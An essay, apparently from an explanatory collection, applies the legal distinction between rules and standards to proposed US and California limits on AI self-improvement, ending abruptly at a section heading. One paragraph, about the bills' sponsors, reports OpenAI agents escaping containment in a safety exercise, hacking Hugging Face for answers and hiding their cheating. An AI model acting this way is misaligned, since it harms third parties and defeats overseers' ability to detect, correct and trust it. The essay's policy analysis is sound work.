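# Rules versus standards in the choice of legal limits on AI self-improvement

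## Rules, standards and the limits proposed for AI that builds AI

In legal theory, a rule is a legal command whose content the lawmaker largely fixes before people act, while a standard is one whose content a court or agency largely settles afterward. Legal scholars have compared the two forms for decades, usually in the context of road traffic, pollution or tax. In 2026 the comparison was extended to the question of what limits, if any, the law should put on using AI systems to develop their own successors.

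Broadly, a legislature can forbid AI self-improvement or allow it within limits that a regulator moves as the technology changes. California's legislature received a bill of each sort on 7 December 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026). State Senator Jerry McNerney proposed a temporary pause on the development of self-improving AI. State Senator Josh Becker proposed to let the state's Office of Emergency Services limit AI research at the largest developers once certain official findings have been made. The McNerney bill is roughly a rule and the Becker bill roughly a standard, but an argument for either bill can easily turn out to be about something else, such as how detailed or harsh the law should be.

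### When a law gets its content

A road authority can post a limit of 100 km/h or require people to drive reasonably. With a posted limit, drivers know in advance which speeds are unlawful, and an officer only has to read a radar gun. With a duty to drive reasonably, drivers have to guess whether a court would later find their speed reasonable for the road and the weather. Parchomovsky and Stein (2015), in *Catalogs*, explain that people learn the precise implications of a standard only after the fact, and cite as an example the "reasonable and prudent" test that Montana adopted for daytime driving.

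The usual reference on this distinction is *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) by Louis Kaplow, a law-and-economics scholar at Harvard. Kaplow distinguishes the two by whether the law's content is set before people act, as with a rule, or afterwards, as with a standard. He argues that this timing matters because it affects what a law costs to create, follow and apply.

*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) gives an example from water pollution. A rule lists the hazardous substances that nobody may release into the water supply. A standard forbids the release of "hazardous substances" and leaves a court to decide, after a release, whether the substance was hazardous. The two laws have the same aim and could end up forbidding the same chemicals, but only the rule lets a factory manager look up beforehand whether a substance is forbidden.

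The distinction between rules and standards is a matter of degree. A law with a partial list of hazardous chemicals, or with criteria for what counts as hazardous, falls between the two. For Kaplow, the distinction also depends much more on what people can find out in advance than on the wording of the law. Suppose a statute bans "hazardous" releases without defining the term, but everyone knows that judges will probably follow a recent government study of which chemicals are dangerous. That law is in practice a rule, because the study supplies its content before anyone acts.

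A duty to keep AI risk "acceptable" would be quite rule-like if every developer knew which published safety test the regulator relied on. Conversely, a law might cap "automated AI research" at 20% of a company's computing power. If nobody could say what counts as automated research until a tribunal ruled on it, much of the law's content would be decided only then, and the cap would be less definite than it looks.

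The question of timing is separate from the question of how detailed a law is, though people often confuse the two. They assume that rules are crude and standards are subtle, because a judge who applies a standard can consider everything. Kaplow replies that this imagines a judge with virtually unlimited resources. Standards can be applied crudely, since in an ordinary negligence dispute over a modest sum, the parties do not commission many expert studies and the court does not try to consider every possibility. Rules can also be elaborate. Tax codes are rules, and they are far more detailed than anything a jury would produce if a court asked it what somebody ought to pay. A legislature could write a one-sentence ban on AI-run training or forty pages of definitions and exceptions, and both would be rules.

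The strictness of a limit is also separate from whether it is a rule or a standard. Speed limits of 30 km/h and 200 km/h are equally rules, though the second would restrict almost no one. A duty to take every possible precaution is a standard, and a severe one. *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000) points out that lawmakers have to decide on a law's form as well as its substance. Someone who thinks AI companies should slow down a great deal has taken a position on substance, but it doesn't follow that they should want a rule. A regulator with a broad standard and a low opinion of the industry could stop more research than a narrowly defined ban would.

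### Bans and graduated limits in both forms

The argument over AI that builds AI is in the first place an argument about substance. A prohibition forbids a class of conduct outright, whatever the merits of the single case. Graduated limits are restrictions that tighten or loosen with measured capability, risk or safeguards. Either can take either form, which gives four combinations. ("Compute" in the table is the usual shorthand for the computing power that companies use to train, test or run AI models.)

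| | Rule (content comes before the act) | Standard (content comes after the act) |
|---|---|---|
| **Prohibition** | No training run without human sign-off | No "unsafe" self-improvement |
| **Graduated limits** | A fixed percentage cap on compute for automated research, with a lower percentage at each higher level of measured capability | A duty to keep the risk from automated research "acceptable" |

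A law that requires approval before training flatly prohibits training without it, even if the run is small or turns out to be harmless. Ginns, Preston and Murray (2026), in *How to govern self-improving AI*, propose something close to this, in which a person would have to approve the creation of every successor model. The requirement is part of a larger monitoring scheme, which they present as the alternative to a moratorium (a prohibition that ends at a date or on a stated condition) because they see no prospect of every leading developer agreeing to one. A flat prohibition can evidently be part of an otherwise graduated design.

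The ban on "unsafe" conduct has a real precedent in SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to a summary from the California State Assembly, the bill would have prohibited releasing or using models that pose an "unreasonable risk" of catastrophic harm. Although this is grammatically a prohibition, a developer could not have learned from those words alone which models it was free to release, because someone would have had to judge case by case whether the risk was reasonable.

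Becker's bill comes nearest to the percentage cap. The San Francisco Focal's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes a limit on the share of compute that the five fastest-moving developers could devote to self-improvement, which the emergency services office would adjust every quarter. For a developer this is a rule so long as the office announces the figure before the quarter starts, because the limit is then set before the developer acts, whether by the legislature or by an agency. But the office has to use the kind of judgement that a standard calls for when it chooses the figure, so for the regulator the same law is something like a standard. The headline of CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* describes the bill as "speed limits", which is a good comparison if the speed limits are reset every quarter.

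Prohibition versus graduated limits is a different choice from rule versus standard. In practice the two choices tend to go together. A legislature that forbids a whole class of conduct leaves little to decide afterwards except whether the conduct occurred. If it wants limits to follow risk, somebody has to measure the risk, and for a new AI system that still takes a good deal of judgement. But the choices don't always go together, so it helps to check which one a given argument is about. Companies' need to know where they stand is a reason to prefer rules, and a graduated cap with published numbers would meet that need. Someone who says that nobody should be doing this at all is arguing for prohibition, and could consistently support a vaguely worded ban that would leave companies guessing.

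The two standards in the table are also more alike than the two rules. A court deciding whether self-improvement was "unsafe" will consider much the same questions as a regulator deciding whether a risk was acceptable. In practice, a ban on unsafe conduct works like a permission with a penalty for misjudging the risk. Prohibition therefore has a distinct effect mainly when the legislature writes it as a rule.

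### Why rules misfire

A characteristic fault of rules is that they don't match their purposes exactly. In *Rules and the Rule of Law*, the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer (1991) traces this to the fact that a rule is a generalisation with a background purpose. For example, a restaurant owner who wants guests to eat in peace puts up a "No dogs allowed" sign because dogs often bark and beg. The sign is easier to apply than the purpose, but it excludes a well-behaved guide dog that would bother nobody, and as worded it allows a bear.

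A law is over-inclusive when it forbids harmless conduct as well as harmful conduct, as the sign does with the guide dog. It is under-inclusive when it permits some of the harmful conduct, as the sign does with the bear. Many rules are both. Schauer also mentions the minimum driving age of sixteen, which is meant to keep irresponsible drivers off the road. Everyone who votes for that limit knows that some fifteen-year-olds are careful and some forty-year-olds are reckless.

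Letting the waiter use common sense would solve this problem, but the sign would then stop being a rule. If the staff admit or refuse each animal according to whether it would disturb the guests, the sign is only a rule of thumb, and they could take it down without changing anything. Schauer says a rule exists when officials treat the generalisation as a reason for their decision even when it misfires. He compares two instructions to a police officer. An officer told to ticket all drivers who exceed 55 mph and no others measures speeds, but may not decide what speed is unlawful or who deserves an excuse. An officer told to "ensure safe driving" makes both of those decisions.

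Rules sometimes misfire because they keep the decision away from the person on the spot. This is why Schauer discusses rules mainly as devices for allocating power, and regards the more familiar arguments from certainty and predictability as often overstated. Whether the misfires are worth accepting depends a lot on how far one trusts the person who would otherwise decide, which in the AI case means the regulator. One intermediate arrangement is to let an official decide each case on its merits, counting the value of a stable rule among them.

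Kaplow's separation of timing from detail suggests another remedy for an over- or under-inclusive rule, which is to make it more detailed. The restaurant's sign could add an exception for guide dogs, and it could say "animals" instead of "dogs" to keep out bears. This works up to a point, but Schauer had already observed that even a rule that fits its purpose perfectly when drafted can go wrong in circumstances that nobody could have imagined. This problem matters more when the subject changes quickly. AI development changes much faster than restaurants do, and a definition of "training run" that covers every dangerous case today may well fail to do so in a year.

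The two errors also differ in how easy they are to repair. An official who lets the guide dog in seems to claim less authority than one who reads "dogs" to include bears. Schauer is wary of relying on this difference, since it assumes a particular view of whether wrongly using official power is worse than wrongly failing to use it. Still, the difference is troubling for AI law. Courts and agencies may find ways to soften a ban that turns out to forbid harmless research, but if the ban misses a dangerous technique, developers can probably keep using that technique until the legislature amends the law.

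### From AI-written code to a closed loop

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produces new AI systems. It has happened in stages, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes from the company's own experience. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time.

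Until 2023 people at Anthropic wrote the code themselves. Then chatbots began to produce short snippets, which engineers copied into their files. From 2025 coding agents, AI systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions, wrote and edited code directly, sometimes whole files at a time. By mid-2026 agents were running code and handing hours of work to other agents, and Claude was writing most of the code added to Anthropic's software. Anthropic described a further stage, still to come, in which agents would build and train the next model themselves, and that model could then build its successor.

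AI research involves deciding which experiments to run and interpreting the results, as well as writing code. In a project from April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Performance was measured by how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's score alone and the strong model's score after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% of it in 800 cumulative hours, with roughly $18,000 of compute. The research was heavily automated, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

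Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems improve themselves, or build successors that can improve further, with little or no human participation. Ginns and colleagues divide this loop into the jobs of proposing a change, implementing it, evaluating it and integrating it into the system or its successor. A developer can automate these jobs one at a time, and each of them only partly, so there is no obvious point at which automation becomes self-improvement, and any law on the subject has to set one. Ginns and colleagues define the closed loop as one "without human involvement". That definition is sensible for an essay, but a statute that copied it might not apply to a company that kept one employee to press a button.

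A legislator might want limits because, as Anthropic acknowledges, AI systems that can fully build their own successors might increase the risk that people lose control over AI. Ginns and colleagues add that governance in fields such as nuclear power and aviation has always assumed that people can understand the work, keep up with it and hold someone accountable for it. They say that a closed loop of AI building AI undermines all three assumptions.

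### The positions and where they part

One position favours outright prohibition. McNerney's bill would impose what KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) calls a temporary moratorium. According to Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026), a federal bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. McNerney's bill targets a way of reaching that result rather than the result itself.

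The rival position favours graduated limits with room for case-by-case judgement. Becker's bill is the most developed example. According to *RTFB*, a close reading of the bill by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), it includes proportional limits on compute for AI research, minimum spending on safety and security, a delay before new models may do AI research, and possible limits on capability, with the government adjusting the limits over time.

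Mixed designs combine a fixed rule with discretion over when or how it applies. According to Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, Representative Ro Khanna plans a federal bill that would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist. The ban would be a fixed rule, but when it ended would depend on someone's judgment of what counts as a safeguard.

People who hold these positions disagree on four points:

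1. What the line catches and misses, which is the problem of the guide dog and the bear.
2. Error cost, the loss from forbidding what was safe or permitting what was dangerous. Someone who thinks that one dangerous mistake could be irreversible will put up with many needless refusals, and someone who expects large benefits from the research will not.
3. The cost of writing the law and of enforcing it, where enforcement cost means what it takes to detect, prove and punish a breach.
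4. Regulatory capture, the bending of a regulator's decisions toward the interests of those it regulates. The worry is most familiar as an objection to discretion, though companies can also lobby over the wording of a rule before it passes.

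## The case for an outright prohibition

Supporters of prohibition agree that companies should not decide for themselves whether to build AI that builds AI, but they disagree about what the law should forbid. Some would forbid a process, such as self-improvement, others a capability, such as superintelligence, and others proceeding without approval. This choice largely determines whether a ban works as a rule, because a developer can check some of these things in advance much more easily than others.

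### What the proposals forbid

The idea of a limit on AI self-improvement predates the current bills. In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings on the risks of advanced AI. Their joint statement, which Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao signed, set out several "red lines". One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself, or build new systems of similar or greater ability, "without explicit human approval and assistance".

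The Beijing line has no end date and covers every AI system, whoever runs it. It would let a developer go on improving its systems as long as people approved and took part. The words "and assistance" make the line stricter than a requirement for approval alone, because a manager who signs off on a week of unattended work by AI agents has approved the work but hardly assisted with it. The scientists did not specify who must approve or how much help is enough. That is reasonable in a declaration without legal force, but a statute would have to settle both.

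Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a limit based on capability. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, announced on 3 September 2026 and introduced on 23 September, would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI. It would apply to any person or entity.

The ban's definition of superintelligence changed in those three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar that accompanied the announcement, defined it as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The bill as introduced covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). Both versions also cover systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment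 of humanity.

This was a considerable change, because models that match people across a broad range of tasks are arguably on sale already, whereas "most domains" sets a higher bar. Under either wording, somebody has to choose the tasks, the tests and the people to compare models with. The ban allows no exceptions, and individuals who break it could spend up to 20 years in prison, but a developer could not easily tell from the definition whether its next model would be illegal. In this respect it resembles California's vetoed ban on "unreasonable risk", which was worded as a prohibition but would have worked mostly as a standard.

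The pause is much closer to a rule, because it covers systems trained with 10^25 or more computing operations, a number a developer can estimate before training starts. The European Union's AI Act uses the same figure to presume that a model poses systemic risk. The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, as Stan reports. A licensing scheme would then replace the prohibition for everything short of superintelligence. Companies would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit their plans before development and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

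The bill addresses self-improvement less directly, and accounts differ on how. Roll Call reports that Casar said the bill bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include being able to deceive humans or modify their own functions. Stan reports that the official summary treats self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. If the ability to self-modify alone makes a system illegal, the bill prohibits much self-improving AI well before superintelligence. If it is only a warning sign, the department decides how to respond. In *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the magazine Reason objects that AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban, "by its sponsors' own account". That objection is much stronger if the precursor traits are themselves illegal.

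The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, has called for both a prohibition and a looser limit. Its October 2025 statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to last at least until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support. In September 2026 its policy director, in *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), urged countries to press companies to "immediately limit" recursive self-improvement until researchers have worked out how to make it safe.

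This second request targets a process and is addressed first to governments. It includes a condition for ending the limit but doesn't specify who decides when that condition is met. "Limit" could mean stopping altogether or only doing less, so someone who favoured Becker's adjustable cap on compute could also sign it. The open-ended condition brings Brakel's request close to a moratorium, because companies would stay restricted until the safety research was finished.

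McNerney's California bill, SB 11, comes closest to banning AI that builds AI as such. Mowshowitz calls it "an outright moratorium", in contrast to the movable limits in Becker's bill, SB 27. As a state law, it would apply only to companies with a sufficient connection to California, but those include Anthropic and OpenAI, which are headquartered in San Francisco.

SB 11 would temporarily restrict a process, but news accounts differ on which part of the process it covers. KTVU describes a moratorium on self-improving AI, which might apply only to systems that succeed in improving themselves. The San Francisco Focal describes a pause on developing the technology of recursive self-improvement, which would also cover failed experiments. Under either version, officials would have to decide how much human participation takes a project outside the ban. Another of McNerney's measures would have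 outside evaluators oversee AI development continuously.

### Why the sponsors distrust case-by-case decisions

Sanders and Casar argue mostly from the companies' own record. A press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, notes that Meta said it would "stop development" and OpenAI that it would "halt further development" if their technology went beyond what they could operate safely. Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. The two lawmakers say none of the three companies has taken meaningful steps to keep its word.

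In legal theory, each of these pledges is a standard that the company applies to itself. A company that promises to stop when its safeguards are inadequate must judge their adequacy itself, even though it would lose by stopping. Such a promise is hard to enforce because the company can always say that its safeguards were adequate. Casar made a related point to reporters, saying, according to Roll Call, that voluntary commitments based on a company's own risk tolerance are "not how this works in any other industry".

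The sponsors also cite an incident from July 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that over a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked the AI model host Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, and tried to hide their cheating. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. The incident gives some support to limits that apply before the act, because a regulator who judges conduct afterwards depends on someone noticing it, and here the developer itself was slow to notice. But a prohibition has much the same weakness, since someone must also detect violations of it. The case is therefore strongest for banning things that are visible from outside, such as very large training runs.

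Some people inside the industry agree with the sponsors. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games." He accepts that the technology might turn out well but objects to taking the risk. Others who share the worry stop short of a ban. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary".

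### Holding to a rule when it seems wrong

None of this explains why a prohibition should have no exception for safe cases. Schauer's *Playing by the Rules* (1991) helps answer that question. It builds on the point that a rule has to bind even where its purpose seems to call for a different result. Suppose that in 2028 a developer wants its model to train a successor unattended. A prohibition would forbid this even if every test had come back clean and both the company's scientists and the regulator's staff were confident that it was safe.

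Officials cannot tell a safe model from one that passed the tests for some other reason, so they would be equally confident in both. If the law made an exception for clearly safe runs, they would grant it in both cases. A legislature that doubts anyone can yet tell the two apart therefore has a reason to prohibit both, even though it knows this will block some harmless work.

Schauer calls the resulting tension the "asymmetry of authority". A lawmaker can sensibly demand obedience in every case, even when the person bound by the rule sensibly thinks their case should be an exception. The developer in the example may be right, but the lawmaker has to choose a policy for all developers who feel equally sure, and some of them will be mistaken. Schauer accepts that rules give up the best result in some cases, and he sees them as suited to people who would accept that to avoid the worst results.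 How much safe work is worth giving up for this depends on how much harm each kind of error would do.

Officials can also know the right answer but be afraid to give it. Justice Antonin Scalia made this point about judges in *The Rule of Law as a Law of Rules* (1989), writing that people are more likely to do an unpopular duty if they can stand behind the "solid shield" of a clear principle. A regulator who enforces a fixed limit only has to show that a company exceeded it, whereas a regulator who tells one of the world's most valuable companies that its risk is "unacceptable" has to defend that judgement to the company's lawyers, and probably to a governor as well.

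Scalia thought that a rule also binds the person who lays it down. If he stated a general rule in one judgment, he could not easily abandon it in the next case just because he preferred the other side. This may be the most attractive feature of a prohibition on AI self-improvement. A government that commits itself while the danger seems distant will find it harder to make an exception later, when a rival country appears to be ahead and the exception looks urgent. The commitment also makes it harder for a government to change course for good reasons.

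### Notice and equal treatment

Supporters of rules also appeal to the rule of law, meaning that people should be able to know what the law requires and that it should treat like cases alike. Scalia argued for both. To illustrate the second, he said that children will accept a ban on afternoon television, or even a complete ban, but will be furious if one of them may watch and the others may not.

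Each AI company can say that it would slow down if its rivals did. A prohibition applies the same limit to all of them on the same day. With case-by-case decisions, a company that is refused permission may see a competitor get it based on different tests and a different official's judgement, and it will reasonably suspect favouritism even if there was none.

Kathleen Sullivan, a constitutional scholar, examined these arguments in *The Justices of Rules and Standards* (1992) and found that each has a counterpart on the other side. Rules are fair in that they keep officials from treating people differently on a whim, but standards can also be fair because they let officials consider differences that a rule ignores. For example, a flat ban on AI-run training treats a university group with a small model the same as a frontier developer with a data centre, though hardly anyone would say that they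 pose the same danger. Equal treatment therefore favours rules only once people agree on which cases are alike, and they do not yet agree on this for AI research.

The argument from notice is sounder, but it supports some of the proposals much better than others. Developers can easily tell in advance whether they will cross a threshold of 10^25 operations, but they have little way of knowing whether a system will count as beating people in most domains, and the prospect of prison makes a wrong guess far more serious. The rule-of-law case is therefore strongest for the temporary part of Sanders and Casar's bill and weakest for the permanent part. They could fix the permanent part by naming the tests that would show a system to be superintelligent, although developers could then train their models to fall just short.

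### The parallel with antitrust law

American antitrust law has been choosing between flat bans and case-by-case judgement for more than a century. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids contracts "in restraint of trade". Nearly every contract restrains trade a little, so the courts read the statute as forbidding only unreasonable restraints. Under this "rule of reason", which is a standard in Kaplow's terms, a court examines the market and the effects of the particular agreement. The courts treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal *per se* (in themselves), without that inquiry. Competitors who fix prices, for example, cannot defend themselves by proving that their prices were fair.

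The Supreme Court gave the classic justification for outright prohibition in *Northern Pacific Railway v. United States* (1958). Congress had given the railway about 40 million acres of land, and when the railway sold or leased this land, it often required buyers and tenants to ship their goods on its trains if its rates matched its competitors'. The Court held this illegal without asking how much harm the clauses had done. Justice Hugo Black wrote that certain agreements have such a "pernicious effect on competition" and so little to recommend them that courts conclusively presume them unreasonable. Black thought this presumption made the law more certain and saved courts from long economic investigations, which often proved fruitless.

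That argument assumes that nearly all the agreements in the class are harmful and that finding the few harmless ones costs more than it is worth. If both are true, a court loses little by condemning the whole class. An advocate of prohibition can argue similarly that testing whether a particular self-improving AI system is safe would be slow and expensive and, given the state of the science, might well fail to settle the question.

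The first premise is much harder to transfer. Companies already use AI for a lot of AI research, and most of it has done no obvious harm. Anthropic's experiment of April 2026, in which agents worked on a problem in AI safety, was an attempt to reduce the danger. An advocate could limit the class to closed loops with no human participation, but there are hardly any cases of these, so there is little basis for saying that most are harmful. The more natural argument is that a few very bad outcomes would outweigh many harmless ones. That is a respectable reason for a ban, but it differs from Black's, which was based on how often the agreements did harm.

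### When courts changed their minds

Antitrust law also shows how *per se* rules can go wrong. In *White Motor v. United States* (1963), the Supreme Court declined to apply one to manufacturers that assigned their dealers exclusive territories, because it knew too little about the effects. But four years later, in a case about Schwinn bicycles, it applied one to many such restrictions. It overruled that decision in 1977 because it now accepted that limiting competition among a brand's dealers could help the brand compete with others. In 1997 it dropped the automatic ban on manufacturers setting maximum resale prices.

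The best-known reversal is *Leegin Creative Leather Products v. PSKS* (2007). Leegin made handbags and other accessories, and stopped supplying a Texas shop that sold them at 20% below its minimum price. Minimum resale prices had been illegal *per se* since 1911, so the trial court refused to hear Leegin's expert, who would have testified that its policy helped competition, and Leegin ended up owing nearly $4 million. The Supreme Court overturned the 1911 rule by five votes to four. It accepted economists' arguments that a minimum price can encourage shops to offer better service, because customers can no longer examine a bag in one shop and buy it more cheaply in another.

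Under a prohibition, evidence that a particular policy was harmless is irrelevant, which is why the trial court excluded Leegin's expert. This saves time when the rule is right, but it also means that cases under the rule produce little evidence that it might be wrong. The majority in *Leegin* said that a *per se* rule is appropriate only after courts have had considerable experience with a practice and can predict that they would condemn it almost every time. By that test, a flat ban on AI self-improvement would come far too early.

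Defenders of prohibition can reasonably reply that the courts had time to wait for experience. They had decades of cases about resale prices, and their mistakes usually meant that consumers paid too much for goods. They also had a basis for comparison, because Congress let states permit minimum resale prices from 1937 to 1975. If the feared outcome of AI self-improvement is a permanent loss of human control, nobody can collect a few dozen examples before deciding on the rule. The *Leegin* test is also a limit that judges placed on themselves. Legislatures can forbid something before they have much experience of it, and they often do.

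The reply works only if the danger is irreversible, so it cannot show that the danger is irreversible. It also doesn't remove the need to learn. Justice Stephen Breyer, who dissented in *Leegin*, doubted that courts could easily identify the cases in which a minimum price did more good than harm. A supporter of prohibition could say the same about regulators and AI today, but would find it harder to argue that this will always be true.

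### What has to be true of AI

The jurisprudential argument holds only if a legislature is better at drawing the line in advance than officials would be at judging cases as they arise. Ignorance about AI does not establish this, because legislators share it. A lawmaker who does not know which training methods are dangerous may write a ban that misses them. The legislature's advantage has to come from something else, such as freedom from the pressure of a particular decision, or a willingness to forbid far more than is probably necessary.

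A ban also has to cover enough of the people who could do the prohibited research. A state moratorium could move the research elsewhere, and a national one could leave it to other countries. Casar told reporters that some in the technology industry oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement, according to Roll Call. Under the bill, the new department would work with the State Department towards such agreements. Brakel wants countries to invest in hardware that could verify a future deal between the United States and China. The week the bill was introduced, President Donald Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, so an agreement did not seem close. Graduated limits have the same problem, but it is worse for a total ban because a company or country that complies gives up more.

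Finally, a temporary prohibition needs a condition for ending it, so that it doesn't end merely because its supporters tire of defending it. Sanders and Casar would end their pause when a department has its staff and its rules, which is fairly easy to check but is weak evidence that AI has become any safer. Brakel's condition is that the safety research has been done, which directly concerns safety but would be very hard to check. Representative Ro Khanna's planned ban would last until federal safeguards exist, so someone would later have to make a similar judgement.

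Safety research may also require some of the work the law forbids. To learn whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one that is helping to build its successor, scientists will probably have to test a small version of that arrangement at some point. Banning such experiments could delay the evidence needed to lift the moratorium, but exempting them would require somebody to decide which experiments qualify.

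## The case for graduated limits and case-by-case judgement

A ban on AI self-improvement would either block useful safety experiments or require someone to decide which ones to exempt. Supporters of graduated limits conclude that case-by-case judgement is unavoidable and should be left to a regulator with good information and the power to act on it. Companies could keep automating their research while the regulator monitored them, and the regulator would slow them down if the work began to advance faster than their ability to control it.

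State Senator Josh Becker makes this case for SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. According to The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026), he fears "an explosive growth in capabilities" and wants people to be able "to cap that, to throttle it back". He says competition is "fueling nonstop acceleration that is eclipsing safety checks" (quoted in White, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke alongside him, said the companies know the danger but will not risk falling behind.

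A ban would also answer that complaint, since it would hold back every competitor at once. Senator Josh Becker's proposal differs because a throttle can be loosened later. In *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers*, his office describes the aim as making sure that AI safety "keeps pace with innovation", which assumes that innovation will continue.

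### What SB 27 would require

The bill would first require large frontier developers to publish monthly reports on how they divide their compute between risk mitigation, research and development, and serving customers, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Independent evaluators would check the figures. Becker said the cost of these checks was still being worked out, The San Francisco Focal reports. The rest of the bill depends on these reports, because the Office of Emergency Services could hardly limit a share of compute without knowing its size.

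The three categories would need careful definitions. When Anthropic's agents worked on an open problem in AI safety in April 2026, they were doing both risk mitigation and automated AI research. A developer would prefer to report such a project as risk mitigation.

The second requirement is the cap on the share of compute that may go to AI research. If the office set it at 30%, a developer with 100,000 chips could use 30,000 of them for the capped research, and could use 60,000 if it later bought another 100,000 chips. The cap limits how a company divides its compute, not how much research it does in total. To limit the total, the office would have to keep lowering the percentage or use another power. Mowshowitz writes that the bill might also allow "full speed limits and even absolute limits on capability advancement", which would close this gap. He also reports that an OpenAI employee known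 as Roon supports other parts of the bill but has mixed feelings about it because of the fractional caps.

The cap's effect depends on which research it covers. The San Francisco Focal describes a cap on compute for recursive self-improvement, Data Governance Signal describes a cap on compute for building more capable systems, and Mowshowitz describes limits on AI research and development. A developer could comply with the first by having people do the work instead of AI, but the other two would require it to do less of the work, whether people or AI did it.

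Third, developers would have to wait before using a new model internally to train others. Suppose a developer takes 16 weeks to build each model, and the law requires a four-week wait before that model can work on the next. The cycle lengthens modestly, from 16 weeks to 20. But if automation cut the building time to one week, the same wait would lengthen the cycle from one week to five. A fixed delay therefore slows development only a little at an ordinary pace, but a lot in the runaway case that Becker fears. This is arguably the best-designed part of the bill, since it would work this way even if the office never changed the length of the wait.

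Finally, the office could require developers to spend a minimum share of their compute on risk mitigation. This wouldn't necessarily slow research, because a company could take that compute from serving customers instead. The requirement would work better with the cap, which stops research from using all the remaining compute.

### What has to happen before the office acts

According to The San Francisco Focal, the office could step in if AI advanced fast enough to threaten security or developers' ability to control their systems. Data Governance Signal says this would require regulatory findings and a review of less burdensome options. The Focal mentions working with the companies on alternatives as one possibility. It also says lawmakers would make the findings, which would be odd for an emergency power because legislatures usually act slowly.

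The reports leave some doubt about whether a cap and a delay would apply from the start. The San Francisco Focal's first article describes limits that companies "would face" and that the office would review every quarter, whereas its second describes powers that stay unused until the office makes the findings. In the first version, companies would get a rule immediately and the office would use its judgement to adjust it. In the second, companies would have to do little more than report until the office had made a judgement, and people could argue for a long time over the phrase "could threaten".

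Requiring findings before limits apply also determines who loses when the evidence is unclear. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, a developer would need approval before building or releasing advanced AI, so a project would not go ahead if nobody could tell whether it was safe. If SB 27 requires findings first, the same uncertainty would let the project continue. Supporters of graduated limits can defend this on the grounds that the state normally has to justify stopping anyone from doing something. But the bill would then offer the least protection against risks that officials poorly understand.

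A quarterly review may also be too slow. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has considered scenarios in which capability jumps as large as the one that came with Anthropic's Claude Mythos happen every week or every day. At the weekly rate, about thirteen jumps would happen between reviews. The delay would still slow that process, but the office would be setting its numbers for a situation that had already passed.

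### Cases that the drafter did not foresee

The theoretical argument for leaving room for judgement is that lawmakers cannot foresee the cases their rules will cover. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, made this argument in "Problems with Rules" (1995). Like Schauer, he saw that a rule can begin to produce bad results when circumstances change. People can also evade a rule by finding conduct that causes the same harm but falls just outside its wording. Sunstein still thought that law needed rules, and that the choice between rules and case-by-case judgement depended on the setting.

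AI research is a good example of what worried him. Until 2023, people at Anthropic wrote their own code. A legislature that wanted to keep humans in charge then might have required an engineer to read every line a machine produced. This would have been almost no burden while chatbots supplied short snippets. By mid-2026, when Claude was writing most of the code added to Anthropic's software, the rule would have halted much of the work or, more probably, led engineers to approve thousands of lines they had not read. It also would not have covered agents that chose which experiments to run.

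Sunstein's argument is strongest against limits that only a legislature can amend, and weaker against rules that can be changed quickly. If the emergency services office finds that its cap no longer makes sense, it can announce a new one next quarter. An official applying a broad standard can be just as surprised by a new training method as one applying a rule, but may respond to it without waiting for a new statute.

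### Seven assumptions from 2024

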